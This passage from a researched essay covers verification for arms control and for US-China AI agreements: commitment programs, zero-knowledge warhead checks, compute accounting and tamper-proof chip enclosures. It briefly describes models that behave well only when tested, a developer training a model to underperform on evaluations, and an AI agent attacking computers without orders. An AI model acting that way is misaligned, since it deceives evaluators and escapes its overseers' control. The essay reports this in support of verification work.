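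When the models differ, B would need to work out from A's weights what A's model will do, which researchers don't know how to do. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible. B could simulate the network without understanding it, but would need a copy, and A may want to keep the network secret. The network may also behave differently if it can detect that it is in a simulation. For this reason, DiGiovanni and Clifton's program hides how deep it is in the chain of simulations. Testing a model from the outside has the same problem, since A could train it to behave well on every input that looks like a test and cheat on the rest.

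Rivals could avoid some of this by having a short, readable program check a model's recommendations. A's model could analyse the situation and recommend an action, but the program would block any action that the agreement doesn't permit. B would then have to understand only the program.

Humans and governments have no source code. Oesterheld suggests that laws and constitutions make governments partly transparent, and that a policy such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists resembles a line of code. But legislatures can change laws and leaders can break them.

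A government could instead commit through an AI delegate whose code its rival can read. The rival can then see what the delegate will do if it stays in charge, but the government can switch it off as soon as the deal becomes inconvenient. To make the commitment binding, the government would have to give up the ability to switch the delegate off. It might do so if the delegate controlled only a deposit or the release of a file. In the example with the vulnerable base, however, B's promise not to attack is binding only if B's program controls B's armed forces, and no government is likely to agree to that.

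### The race to commit first

If binding commitments become easy to make, each side may hurry to commit before the other does. In the original dispute, where A's chance of winning was 0.6, a war would give A 50 units and B 30. If A irrevocably commits to fighting unless it gets 69, B does best to accept the remaining 31. But B could instead commit first to fighting unless it gets 49, which would leave A with 51. If both commit at about the same time, their demands add up to 118, more than the 100 units available, and they go to war. Each also has reason to commit before it has properly studied the other's position, which makes incompatible demands more likely.

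One reply is that a conditional commitment can remove the reward for being first. B could publish a program that accepts any reasonable split but fights if A's program demands more than 60. If A reads this in time, it gains nothing by demanding 69. The two sides still need compatible ideas of what is reasonable, because war also follows if A's program insists on at least 62. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that parties would need to coordinate on a target outcome or be flexible about it.

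The parties could also submit their programs to a neutral server that opens both at once. A would then gain nothing by submitting early, because a commitment that B hasn't seen can't influence B's choice. But A could publish its program beforehand and prove that it can't withdraw the program.

In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer describes another approach, in which the parties take turns making small commitments. In the prisoner's dilemma, A first commits to cooperating with 40% probability and leaves the rest of its program open. If B refuses to make a similar commitment, A's program will defect the rest of the time, and B can get at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. That is less than the 2 B can expect if they continue, so B adds a line that cooperates with 40% probability. A then adds another line, which takes effect if its first one doesn't, and so on.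 After five lines each, both are committed to cooperating with about 92% probability.

Neither side has to risk everything on its first move, and a rash commitment does limited damage. If B stopped after A's first line, A would get 0.6 instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting. Deng and Conitzer proved that parties can always reach cooperation in this way. States could disarm the same way by destroying a few weapons at a time, which would also make each step hard to reverse. But they would first have to agree on where the steps should lead, which is what they disagree about in a dispute over how to divide 100 units.

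## Verifying nuclear warheads without revealing their design

When two states disarm by destroying a few warheads at a time, each needs to know that the other is destroying real ones. A state could hand over a dummy and keep the warhead, or remove some of the plutonium first. An inspector who could look inside would notice either, but would also learn how the warhead works. That knowledge could help a rival. It could also help another country build a bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to give that kind of help.

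Treaties between the United States and Russia have avoided the problem by limiting deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors can track through missile silos, submarines and bombers (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*). Warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement have no launcher to count. To verify limits on those, an inspector would have to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning anything about its design.

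### A green or red light

Engineers have worked since the 1990s on information barriers, devices that measure an object's radiation in secret, compare the readings with agreed criteria, and show only a green or red light. The host, which owns the warhead, has to make sure that the device can't leak secrets (certification), and the inspector has to make sure that the light reflects a genuine measurement (authentication). These needs conflict because the host wants to keep the device in its own custody, where it could tamper with it, and won't let the inspector take it apart once it has measured a warhead.

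On 16 August 2000, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States measured a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, in front of Russian officials. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the scientists confirmed the pit's declared characteristics without releasing classified information. Their device checked six properties. For example, the object had to contain at least 500 grams of plutonium, and the neutron readings from eight banks of detectors had to stay within 15% of their average, a sign that the object was symmetrical.

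To show that the device worked, the Americans first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the readings in full view. They then closed the barrier, measured the pit, and remeasured whichever sample the Russians chose, to show that its result had not changed.

The attribute method checks for properties that both sides agree a warhead should have. Glaser and colleagues point out that a host that knows the thresholds also knows which fakes will pass. It could remove plutonium from a pit, for instance, as long as 500 grams remained and the pit stayed symmetrical. The template method is harder to fool because the device compares the object with a detailed measurement of a warhead that both sides already accept as real, but somebody then has to protect that measurement.

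The Los Alamos device built on the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002 on ways for the agency to verify plutonium from weapons. Experts from all three co-wrote a paper on the equipment, *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), showing that rival weapons laboratories could cooperate on the engineering.

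### What Britain and Norway learned about each other's equipment

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007, and each built a prototype. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a test of both prototypes in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. The countries swapped roles, so Norway played a nuclear state dismantling a bomb and Britain sent the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium.

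The barrier gave a green light all four times the inspectors used it. However, the host had supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and nobody authenticated it during the exercise. The designers had anticipated this problem and built the barrier from ordinary commercial parts in separate modules. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module with a spare, then take the original away to examine, so a host that tampered with a module would risk discovery. After a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

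The inspectors used a similar method for the seals on containers and doors. The host supplied the seals, but the inspectors added glitter in clear glue and photographed the random pattern. They later compared photographs on their own computers, outside the secure area. If the host replaced a seal, it could not reproduce the glitter pattern. Some seals, however, peeled off the painted walls. The inspectors also sometimes outnumbered the host's staff, so a few of them had the chance to take measurements unsupervised.

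Both teams finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations. But the inspectors could confirm only that the same object had moved through the whole process. No measurement proved that it had been a bomb to begin with. The two governments call this the initialization problem.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the two countries later tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. They also wrote its software twice, once in a high-level language and once in one closer to machine code, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. After eight years they still described the device as a research tool. Satisfying both sides that the equipment was genuine, and then guarding it against tampering, had proved complicated and slow.

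The 2015 paper also distinguishes trust, a belief about the other side's motives, from confidence, which rests on evidence. States that barely trust each other can still have high confidence that they would detect cheating. The two governments warn that inspectors who get on well with their hosts may mistake trust for confidence.

### Adding the missing neutrons

An information barrier measures secret data and is designed to then hide it. Glaser and colleagues looked for a measurement that would produce no secret data. They drew on zero-knowledge proofs and illustrated the idea with two bags of marbles.

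Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in each bucket. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. If each holds 913, the bags almost certainly match, but Bob can't tell how many of the 913 came from a bag.

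The version for warheads appeared in their *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It compares a test item with a reference warhead by sending a beam of neutrons through each. Dense parts block more neutrons, so detectors behind the object would normally record an image of its interior. The method cancels out that image:

1. The two sides agree how many neutrons each detector should record with nothing in the way, for example 1,000.
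2. In private, the host measures how many neutrons get through a real warhead at each position. It then preloads each detector with the complement, meaning the number needed to bring the total to 1,000.
3. The host presents the reference warhead, the test item and two preloaded sets of detectors. The inspector chooses at random which set goes with which object.
4. The operators expose both objects to the beam, and each side checks its strength with its own instrument.
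5. The inspector reads the totals. If the test item matches, every detector shows about 1,000.

With three detectors, the numbers might look like this:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preload | 700 | 300 | 500 |
| Neutrons through a real warhead | 300 | 700 | 500 |
| Total for a real warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neutrons through a fake | 300 | 700 | 650 |
| Total for the fake | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,150 |

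The fake lets too many neutrons through at the third position, perhaps because the host has removed some plutonium. Neutron counts vary randomly, typically by about the square root of the total, or about 32 here. An excess of 150 is almost five times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

For a real warhead, the inspector might see counts of 1,021, 968 and 1,007. The inspector learns nothing about the design from these numbers, because detectors with no preload and no object in front of them would give the same kind of result. The random variation gives nothing away either, because the preload and the later exposure each follow a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for random counts, and their sum is also Poisson. Its spread depends only on the expected total of 1,000, not on how much of it came from the preload.

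Because the inspector assigns the preloaded sets at random, the host can't rely on a preload tailored to the fake. Suppose the host preloads one set with 700, 300 and 350, so that the fake also gives 1,000 everywhere. If the inspector puts that set behind the reference warhead, the third detector shows only 850. The host escapes detection only if the inspector happens to put each set behind the object it was prepared for, which has a 50% chance in each round. The chance of escaping detection in all five rounds is 1 in 32, and Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% by then.

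Testing many items together is faster. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, consider n items, one of which is the reference. The host's best way to cheat is to make all the others fake, with preloads to match. It then escapes if the inspector gives the one honest preload to the reference, which has a probability of 1/n, or if the measurement misses a mismatch, with probability β. The chance of escape is at most

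1/n + (1 − 1/n)β

With ten items and β = 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A second independent round would reduce it to about 0.04.

### Experiments and their limits

Philippe and colleagues also built a working version. Their detectors were tubes of superheated droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles stay in place, so the detectors need no electronics that either side could hack. In place of a warhead, the researchers arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal hood and put seven detectors behind them.

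A matching arrangement gave a flat result at about 1,200 bubbles per detector. The researchers then tested four fakes. They easily detected three: one with its left and right sides swapped, one with an extra steel cube, and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. A genuine match would give a result at least that uneven about 1.3% of the time, so the researchers recommended repeated tests or a stricter criterion. The experiment used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

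A 2019 experiment, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, tested a different way to hide a warhead's design. Each isotope absorbs neutrons at characteristic energies, so a slower neutron beam can reveal an object's composition as well as its shape. The host places a filter of secret composition in the beam, and the inspector sees only the combined effect of the object and the filter. For a real warhead, a filter containing one or two kilograms of plutonium would leave the inspector with upper limits on the warhead's contents that are too loose to be useful. An earlier simulation, *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, suggested that such measurements could take less than a second.

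In September 2014, experts in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control met at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States to look for weaknesses in the preloading method. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) praises the inspector's late choice, which could reduce the need to authenticate equipment, but warns that the method protects the secret only when the objects match. A misaligned warhead would leave visible outlines of its parts. If the beam failed to switch on, the inspector would see the preload and could subtract it from 1,000 to recover the image.

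Small errors could also add up over many inspections, even if each result looked flat. Marleau and colleagues suggest mixing the readings from all the detectors so that the inspector can't tell which detector each one came from. A single bad reading would still reveal a fake, though perhaps also a little about the design. Before the inspection starts, inspectors will also want to see the equipment reject a false item, but a rejection is what leaks information.

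The panel's most serious objection was about the reference warhead. The method shows only that objects are identical, so a host could present ten identical empty containers. Glaser and colleagues suggested taking the reference from a deployed missile. The panel added that inspectors could choose several missiles at random and check that their warheads match. A host could defeat this only by putting fakes on a large share of its missiles. If half carried the same fake, three random choices would all be fake one time in eight, and the host would have given up half of its deterrent. This is a strong safeguard for deployed warheads, but it doesn't help with old types kept only in storage.

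### Encrypted declarations

Comparing warheads does not show how many a state has or where they are. States could exchange lists of their warheads and locations, but a rival could use the locations to target them. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes declarations that the other side can check without being able to read them.

The main tool is a cryptographic commitment. The host combines each warhead's record with a random number and hands over only a hash of the result. The hash hides the record, but the host can't change the record later without the mismatch showing. When inspectors visit a site, the host can reveal that site's records and random numbers for them to check against the hashes. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that the hidden records obey the treaty, for example that the total number of warheads is below a limit.

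A state might suspect its rival had built a weakness into the hash function. The protocol therefore combines hash functions that the two sides trust separately, including the Russian standard, GOST. The researchers have built a prototype and simulated the exchange. But a commitment only stops a state from changing its declaration later. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared warheads and authenticate the declared ones.

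### Why no treaty has used these methods

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), two political scientists argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that they give the inspecting side a military advantage. The authors first work out when a deal without inspections can last. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition is approximately

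[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret arms programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each period, and success is worth G more than being caught. The left side is what the cheater risks. S is the total gain from the deal, the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, and τ is the chance of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded.

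Suppose λ = 0.1, G = 100 and k = 2, so the temptation is 8. If the host's reward S is 20, the deal lasts as long as τ is at least one third. Inspections can raise τ, but if they expose the host's weaknesses, the inspecting side has more to gain from attacking. It then needs a larger share of the benefits to stay in the deal, which leaves less to reward the host. If S falls to 12, τ must be at least 63%. If S falls below 8, even certain detection is not enough.

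Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service because the inspections could have helped the United States overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections.

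A better inspection method also eased the trade-off between verification and secrecy in the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles. The United States proposed inspections almost anywhere, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower access, which included a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. The treaty therefore used privacy-preserving verification, though for missiles rather than warheads.

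The trade-off helps explain why negotiators counted launchers, but it doesn't fully explain the absence of warhead checks. By 2000 the United States had shown Russian officials that it could measure a real pit without revealing classified data, yet no treaty followed. One possible reason is that the devices hide only the warhead's design, and inspectors still have to enter the building. In a 2010 exercise at a British weapons site, the hosts withheld floor plans and details of the containers, and the Norwegian inspectors left without knowing how someone might smuggle material out.

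A more mundane obstacle is that the host's security and safety officials must approve every component. Norway and the United Kingdom expect that changes to a facility's procedures may also need domestic regulators' consent. Bubble detectors would leave less to certify because they contain no electronics. The need for approval can explain years of delay, but the 2000 demonstration shows that a nuclear state can approve such a device if it wants to.

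The question of who builds the equipment also seems manageable, because joint design, random swaps of modules and late choices by the inspector all reduce the need to trust the other side's engineers. Such work needs time and cooperation between rivals, which *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) also considers important for agreements on AI. The initialization problem is harder, particularly for stored warheads. Even so, better evidence about a warhead's origin could have made a partial scheme worthwhile, but states haven't adopted one either.

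From the record, lack of political demand seems the best explanation for why inspectors did not use these devices. In 1995, Russia broke off talks with the United States on exchanging stockpile information, saying that it needed to review its policy on transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons*. Bukharin writes in *Russian and US technology development* that technical solutions became more important in the late 1990s, when it was clear that the two states would not exchange classified information. The devices were therefore partly a substitute for a political agreement. No later treaty limited stored warheads, so inspectors had no reason to use the devices.

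The two states did verify some disarmament in another way. From 1993 to 2013, the United States bought reactor fuel that Russia had made by diluting highly enriched uranium from its weapons stockpile, and paid for each delivery. American monitors could observe the dilution without needing to see a warhead. This showed that Russia had given up the uranium, but not how many warheads it had left.

Demand is now even weaker because New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months while the two sides talked. The United States had turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and called for a new kind of arms control that includes China. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should already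 have begun (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

The leaders of the United States, Russia and China discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". But the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the three countries have had a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament. In December there were still no negotiations on a new treaty.

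Interest in arms control could return quickly. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible, and that states that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Verification equipment takes longer to develop. After eight years of joint work, even Britain and Norway, which are allies, had only a research tool that was not ready for routine inspections. If rivals begin such work only when treaty talks start, they may have to settle for counting missiles again.

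## Checking AI agreements between the United States and China

Inspectors can count AI chips more easily than AI models. A model is a set of files that takes at most a few hours to copy. Training a leading one takes thousands of specialised chips and often several months, and very few companies can make those chips. Proposals for checking an AI agreement between the United States and China therefore tend to start with the chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted an agreement in which the two countries would lead a coalition that restricts the size of training runs and some kinds of AI research.

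Suppose the two states agree that neither will use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, such as single additions or multiplications, to train a model. This figure comes from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required companies to report larger training runs. A treaty might well set a higher cap, but the arithmetic would work the same way.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the job of checking such rules into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that each state used its declared chips as it says it did, and that there was no undeclared use in known or hidden data centres.

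### Accounting for every chip

Nvidia's H100, now an older chip, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at most, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, one chip does 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so a run that reaches the cap takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips could finish it in 29 days.

Over a 90-day quarter, the same data centre has 216 million chip-hours available. Its operator keeps a register of what the chips did, and inspectors check the entries. They don't have to account for every hour. They only need to show that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run, which here means confirming at least 68% of the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a review from MIRI, calls this compute accounting. If N is the number of chips, T the hours available, r the operations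 per chip-hour, u the unexplained share and L the cap, the condition is

u × N × T × r < L

The inspectors have to carry unexplained hours over from one quarter to the next. Otherwise, a state that left 20% unexplained every quarter could finish a forbidden run within six months. The inspectors also need a reliable value for r. If the state secretly gets 60% of the chips' maximum speed, 46 million hours are enough to finish the run. Estimating the best speed a given data centre could reach is still an open problem.

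Inspectors can check a register entry by repeating part of the work. The operator saves snapshots of a model during training and hands over a hash of each, so that it can't change them later. The inspectors pick a random stretch between two snapshots, rerun the training from the first, and see whether they get the second. Hiding a forbidden run within one quarter would require false entries for about 32% of the hours. If repeating a false entry always exposes it, ten random checks would catch the state with a probability of 1 − 0.68<sup>10</sup>, or about 98%. Spreading the run over a year would reduce the false share to 8%, but the inspectors would then have made 40 checks, giving them a 96% chance of catching it.

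Repeating the work requires the code, the training data and the model, the things developers most want to protect. Both sides would have to trust the computers that did the checking, which the MIRI review describes as hard to achieve. Rounding can also make the results differ slightly even when neither side cheats, so the inspectors must allow some error, and a state might design code or data to exploit that allowance. Researchers don't yet have good tests for such tricks.

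A cheaper method makes large training runs impractical without anyone having to inspect code. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates, while chips that answer users' questions send out only text. The MIRI review suggests connecting 128 chips closely to each other but giving the group a very slow link to the outside. On its own, a group of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to reach the cap.

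Suppose the link carries one megabyte per second, which is plenty for text. A full set of updates for a model with 100 billion weights is about 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send. A training run with 100,000 such exchanges would take over 600 years. But if new methods cut the data a thousandfold, the same exchanges would take less than eight months. Inspectors would therefore need to keep lowering the speed limit as training methods improved, and the limit might eventually interfere with ordinary use.

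Inspectors may also want proof that a supposedly idle chip isn't holding a hidden model. They can fill almost all of the chip's memory with random data and then ask for the data back. Memory that holds the random data has no room for anything else.

### Chips that nobody declared

None of this would reveal a secret data centre. A site with 5,000 H100s could reach the cap in 19 months using roughly 7 megawatts, about as much as a large factory. It might easily be missed in satellite images, and several such sites could train one model together. The MIRI review therefore recommends tracking chips from the plants that make them instead of searching for buildings. Few plants can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves and then confirm that it stays where its owner says it is.

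The simplest way to check an AI agreement between the United States and China is to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. The MIRI review says inspectors could start immediately if states gave them access.

A less intrusive check has chips prove their location remotely. A server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most two milliseconds each way, so the chip can't be more than about 600 kilometres away. The test reveals only an approximate location. But if the owner extracts the chip's signing key, as researchers did with secure server chips in 2025, a computer in the permitted area can reply while the chip works somewhere else.

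Even a perfect register would reveal sensitive information. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so a full count of China's chips would show how well the restrictions are working and how many chips China makes itself. Cryptography could hide the totals from an individual inspector, but someone would still have to confirm that the list is complete. The same trade-off between transparency and security has limited arms control.

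### Six sources of evidence

States could combine several kinds of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. The table gives their main features.

| Layer | What it can show | What can stay secret | How a state might evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
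| Security features in AI chips | Which code, data and model a chip used | Everything except the agreed result | Back doors, stolen keys or older chips | Basic versions are common, but not secure enough against states |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether traffic matches the declared work | The traffic, if a sealed computer analyses it | Disguised traffic | Needs years of development, but could fit existing chips |
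| Power meters and other sensors, plus repeated work | How much the chips did, and whether samples match the register | Code and data, if both sides trust the checking computers | Falsified code or data, or unexpectedly efficient chips | Needs new sensors and trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know about violations | Anything outside the agreed subjects | A small, loyal team | Ready |
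| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Topics that the interviewers agree to avoid | Employees who lie well | Ready |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Whatever the other side manages to protect | Counter-espionage | Already in use, but hard for others to check |

Chip features could eventually give the most precise evidence, because they measure the computation itself. A power meter can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a model or answering questions. According to the MIRI review, inspectors probably could not reliably tell the two apart from power use alone when a state is trying to deceive them. It would help if inspectors could briefly see the code and learn what each kind of work looks like on the meter.

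The human sources seem less sophisticated but may be more useful at first. If 200 people know about a forbidden run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A state could therefore keep the team small, which becomes easier as AI agents take over engineering work. It could also threaten the families of anyone who talks.

Using several layers of verification helps a great deal if they fail independently. Six layers that each missed a violation 30% of the time would then all miss it less than once in a thousand cases. In practice the chance would be higher, perhaps much higher, because one government might control the buildings, choose the staff and supply the equipment, and a serious effort to cheat would target all the layers together.

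The cap may not be useful even if measurements are good and reports are honest. If developers halve the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model each year, a model that first needed 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could be trained within the cap after two years. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, or let it compute for longer before it answers. The states would have to renegotiate the cap regularly.

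### A guard in the box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building inspection into the hardware. In this design, called flexHEG, a sealed enclosure holds an AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can read, sign and encrypt them.

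The system could check the training cap as follows:

1. The guarantee processors in a data centre confirm each other's identity through signed messages.
2. Each one measures how much work its chip does on a model.
3. Together they add up the figures and sign a statement that the total is below 10<sup>26</sup>. The statement doesn't reveal the exact total, the model or the data.
4. If the model has to move, the guarantee processor encrypts it so that only approved devices can open it. The total so far could travel with it, so that the developer couldn't stop just below the cap and start counting again elsewhere.

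Because the memory is inside the enclosure, an attacker would have to open the enclosure to install the kind of device that researchers used in 2025. Sensors would detect this and erase the secret keys, so the chip could no longer sign statements. The states could also choose a version that permanently disables the AI chip by burning out tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

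*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for an open-source design, so that each side can look for back doors. Inspectors would still need to scan finished chips and compare them with the published plans, which the paper lists among the problems that still need work. Both sides would also have to monitor the supply chain for the enclosures and guarantee processors.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. The MIRI review estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Chip owners would have to cooperate, so any chip they kept hidden would not get an enclosure.

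### Chips that report and chips that refuse

A flexHEG device could be limited to reporting. Its owner could then exceed the cap, but couldn't obtain a signed statement that it hadn't. Petrie and colleagues also describe devices that enforce rules. In these, the guarantee processor would stop the chip when a run reached the cap, or refuse to start a large run without a valid licence.

A report is useful only if the other side can respond in time. The forbidden run in the example takes 29 days, so a state could finish it and copy the model before a quarterly inspection. Weekly reports would give the other side about three weeks to protest, threaten sanctions or begin a run in response. The commitment problem might remain if AI systems could give one state a lasting military advantage, because that state could decide the model was worth whatever punishment followed.

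Chips that block forbidden work would stop a state from using them for it as long as their security held. But a state that accepted them would give up some control over its economy and armed forces. Someone has to write the chips' rules and sign updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that this could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states that must approve any change.

If both the United States and China must sign each update, neither can change the rules alone. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that a device could stop working if its owner doesn't install an update about every three months. With both rules in place, either government could shut down all the chips in both countries during a crisis by refusing to sign updates, which would give leverage to the side that depended less on AI.

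The two states could instead agree that the old rules stay in force if they can't agree on new ones. This would prevent blackmail, but it might leave a security flaw unrepaired or keep an obsolete cap in place. Another safeguard Petrie and colleagues list is making some uses irrevocable, so that no later rule can forbid them. Hospitals and power companies could then rely on their AI systems whatever happened between the governments.

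A government that can disable chips to enforce an agreement could also use this power at home against a company or a political opponent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends caution with any tool that both verifies and enforces, for example by requiring several parties to approve each action. A device that only reports carries less of this risk and seems a more plausible first step.

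The MIRI review also considers enforcing a treaty through the AI systems themselves. If models do much of a laboratory's work, developers could train them to refuse tasks that break the treaty. The review describes this as probably feasible for current models after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. The other side would also have to confirm that the laboratory was using the version trained to refuse.

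### What companies and institutes have tried

The best-known test of confidential evaluation involved allies. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic to run tests inside a trusted execution environment on Nvidia chips. The setup was meant to keep both the evaluator's questions and the developer's model secret. The partners used harmless stand-ins for both, with GPT-2 (a small public model from 2019) as the model and publicly available biology questions.

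The pilot suggests that the basic procedure works, which could help with rules about dangerous capabilities. For example, two rivals could agree not to release any model that scores above a set level on questions about biological weapons, and neither would have to publish the questions. But GPT-2 is tiny compared with current models, and neither partner had a reason to attack the hardware. Evaluators would also need proof that the tested model was the one in use, which the hash of its weights could provide.

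A harder problem is that a developer could train a model to do badly on tests. The low score would then be misleading even if the questions were genuine, the hardware secure and the score correctly signed. Petrie and colleagues think flexHEG devices could plausibly confirm that no such training took place, though this would be very hard without exposing private details of the training.

Location checks have progressed further because they have commercial and political backing. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre owners monitor their chips, including their location, which it estimates using signal delays and the chips' existing security features. But owners choose to install this software, so it may not work against a state that wants to hide its chips.

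Even companies in the same country can struggle to inspect each other. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two companies nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Those models were already available to any customer, so the companies would have given up far fewer secrets than a treaty would require.

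According to the MIRI review, most of the mechanisms it considers need years of research before anyone can use them. It also concludes that verifying many agreements is still feasible soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can do without much of the technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led by researchers at Oxford, finds that even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

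### From a hotline to Shenzhen

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. IFP, an American think tank, reports more than 1,300 signatories. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying them.

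Those talks grew out of President Donald Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

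The channel resembles the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent in one country attacked computers in the other without orders. However, it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

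Nobody verifies these reports, so each side can withhold an embarrassing incident. Self-reporting is therefore most useful when each side wants the other to know the truth. It is too weak for other purposes, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that it can't replace outside oversight.

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower programme. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), it includes sharing methods for testing models and setting up the direct alert channel.

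Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

A report on the meeting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), quotes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but doesn't mention a military pledge. The two accounts are compatible, but only Bessent's describes a specific promise. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

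Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new pledge would work. The pledge would be much harder to check than a training cap. An officer who approves a list of targets after two seconds is technically involved in the decision, and the record of that approval would be among the army's most closely guarded secrets. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG chips in drones might one day confirm what rules the drones follow, but call this speculative. In a war, a drone's owner could replace the chips.

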